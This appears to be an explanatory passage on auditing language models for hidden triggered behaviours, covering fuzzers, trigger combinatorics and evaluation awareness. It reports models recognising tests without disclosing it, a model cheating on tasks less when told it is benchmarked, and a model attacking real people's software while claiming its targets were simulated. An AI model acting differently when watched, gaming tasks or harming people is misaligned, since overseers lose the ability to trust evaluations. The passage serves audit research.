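An input fuzzer for language models automatically searches for a context that triggers the hidden behaviour. Another language model can change the prompt in meaningful ways, such as translating it or giving the user a different job, whereas swapping random characters, as a software fuzzer does, would mostly produce nonsense. A judge can then score each answer by how close it comes to a suspected behaviour.

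*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* describes a large evolutionary search of this general kind, which Chowdhury and colleagues ran in 2026. They found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it had not, a behaviour that ordinary test prompts had not revealed. The same search found no prompts that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Nobody planted the false claims about code, so they may have given the search partial successes to build on, which a carefully planted conjunction would not.

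Without partial successes, the number of changes per prompt strongly affects how many prompts a fuzzer needs. Suppose a fuzzer has 50 possible changes, each of which adds one feature to a plain English prompt, and three of those features are French, travel and a budget. The table gives the number of prompts needed for a 95% chance of triggering the suitcase assistant, if the fuzzer picks changes at random and all of them can be combined.

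| Changes per prompt | French AND travel AND budget | French OR travel OR budget | Exactly one of French and travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | 49 | 74 |
| 3 | 58,715 | 16 | 25 |
| 10 | 488 | 5 | 8 |
| 25 | 24 | 2 | 5 |
| 50 | 1 | 1 | never |

A fuzzer that makes one change at a time and discards it when nothing happens will never set off an AND trigger. It should make many changes at once, because extra features don't stop an AND or OR trigger from firing. An "exactly one" trigger won't fire if every feature is present, so adding about half of them is a better choice. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger's form could therefore start with half of the features and randomly vary which ones are included.

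Once a crowded prompt triggers the payload, paired tests become much more informative, since the rest of the condition is already in place.

Testers can fit only so many features into one realistic prompt. A message with 25 unrelated features may not make sense, and some features exclude others. Such a message may also look like a test, which is enough to suppress some hidden behaviours.

### Conditions that a recognised test cannot meet

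A trigger condition can include "this is not a test". For example, the condition in the brief that Lamerton and Roger gave Petri at level 3 included evidence that the situation was real and that the user was not a researcher probing the model. An auditor can add French to a prompt, but they can't directly set what the model concludes about its situation. If the model recognises the test, the payload won't appear even when every other part of the condition is present.

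Models don't always disclose that they have recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, quotes UK AISI results in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. If both figures applied to the same set of tests and an auditor discarded every transcript that mentioned a test, the model would still have recognised the test in about 80% of the remaining transcripts.

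Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports a paired test on a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding one sentence that identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative. Fable 5.2 therefore cheated roughly as if its trigger were an AND of an opportunity to cheat and the absence of that sentence, although nobody is known to have planted this behaviour.

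In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how six models responded to warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in evaluations than in comparable real use, whereas a model hiding its bad behaviour from testers would do better in evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured substantially raised or lowered its success rate, depending on whether the description was correct. A paired test that changed only the word "evaluation" would have missed the effect of the test's supposed purpose on these models.

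Anthropic has looked for the same influence inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company's investigators used interpretability tools to judge whether a model treated an audit as a test and let that shape a real choice. They found this in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, the figure doesn't show how the behaviour changed or by how much. An auditor needs to know the direction, because a model may behave better or worse when it recognises a test.

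A model can behave worse when it believes it is being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues examined an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during a UK AISI security test (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). In replays of the test, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid arguments for thinking so. It also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. An auditor could easily meet a trigger condition of "this is only a test", but might then dismiss the hidden behaviour as harmless play-acting. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation.

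The opposite condition, that the model has not recognised a test, may be becoming harder to meet. IAPS quotes an 80% recognition rate for Claude Opus 4.6, up from 72% for the previous model. Suppose the three-part suitcase condition also included this requirement, and the model recognised 80% of tests. If the other parts were independent of this one, only 20% of the tests that used to trigger the payload would still do so, and the number of random tests needed would rise from 2,995 to about 15,000. If the model recognised every test, random tests would never trigger the payload, and the auditor would need prompts that the model takes for real use.
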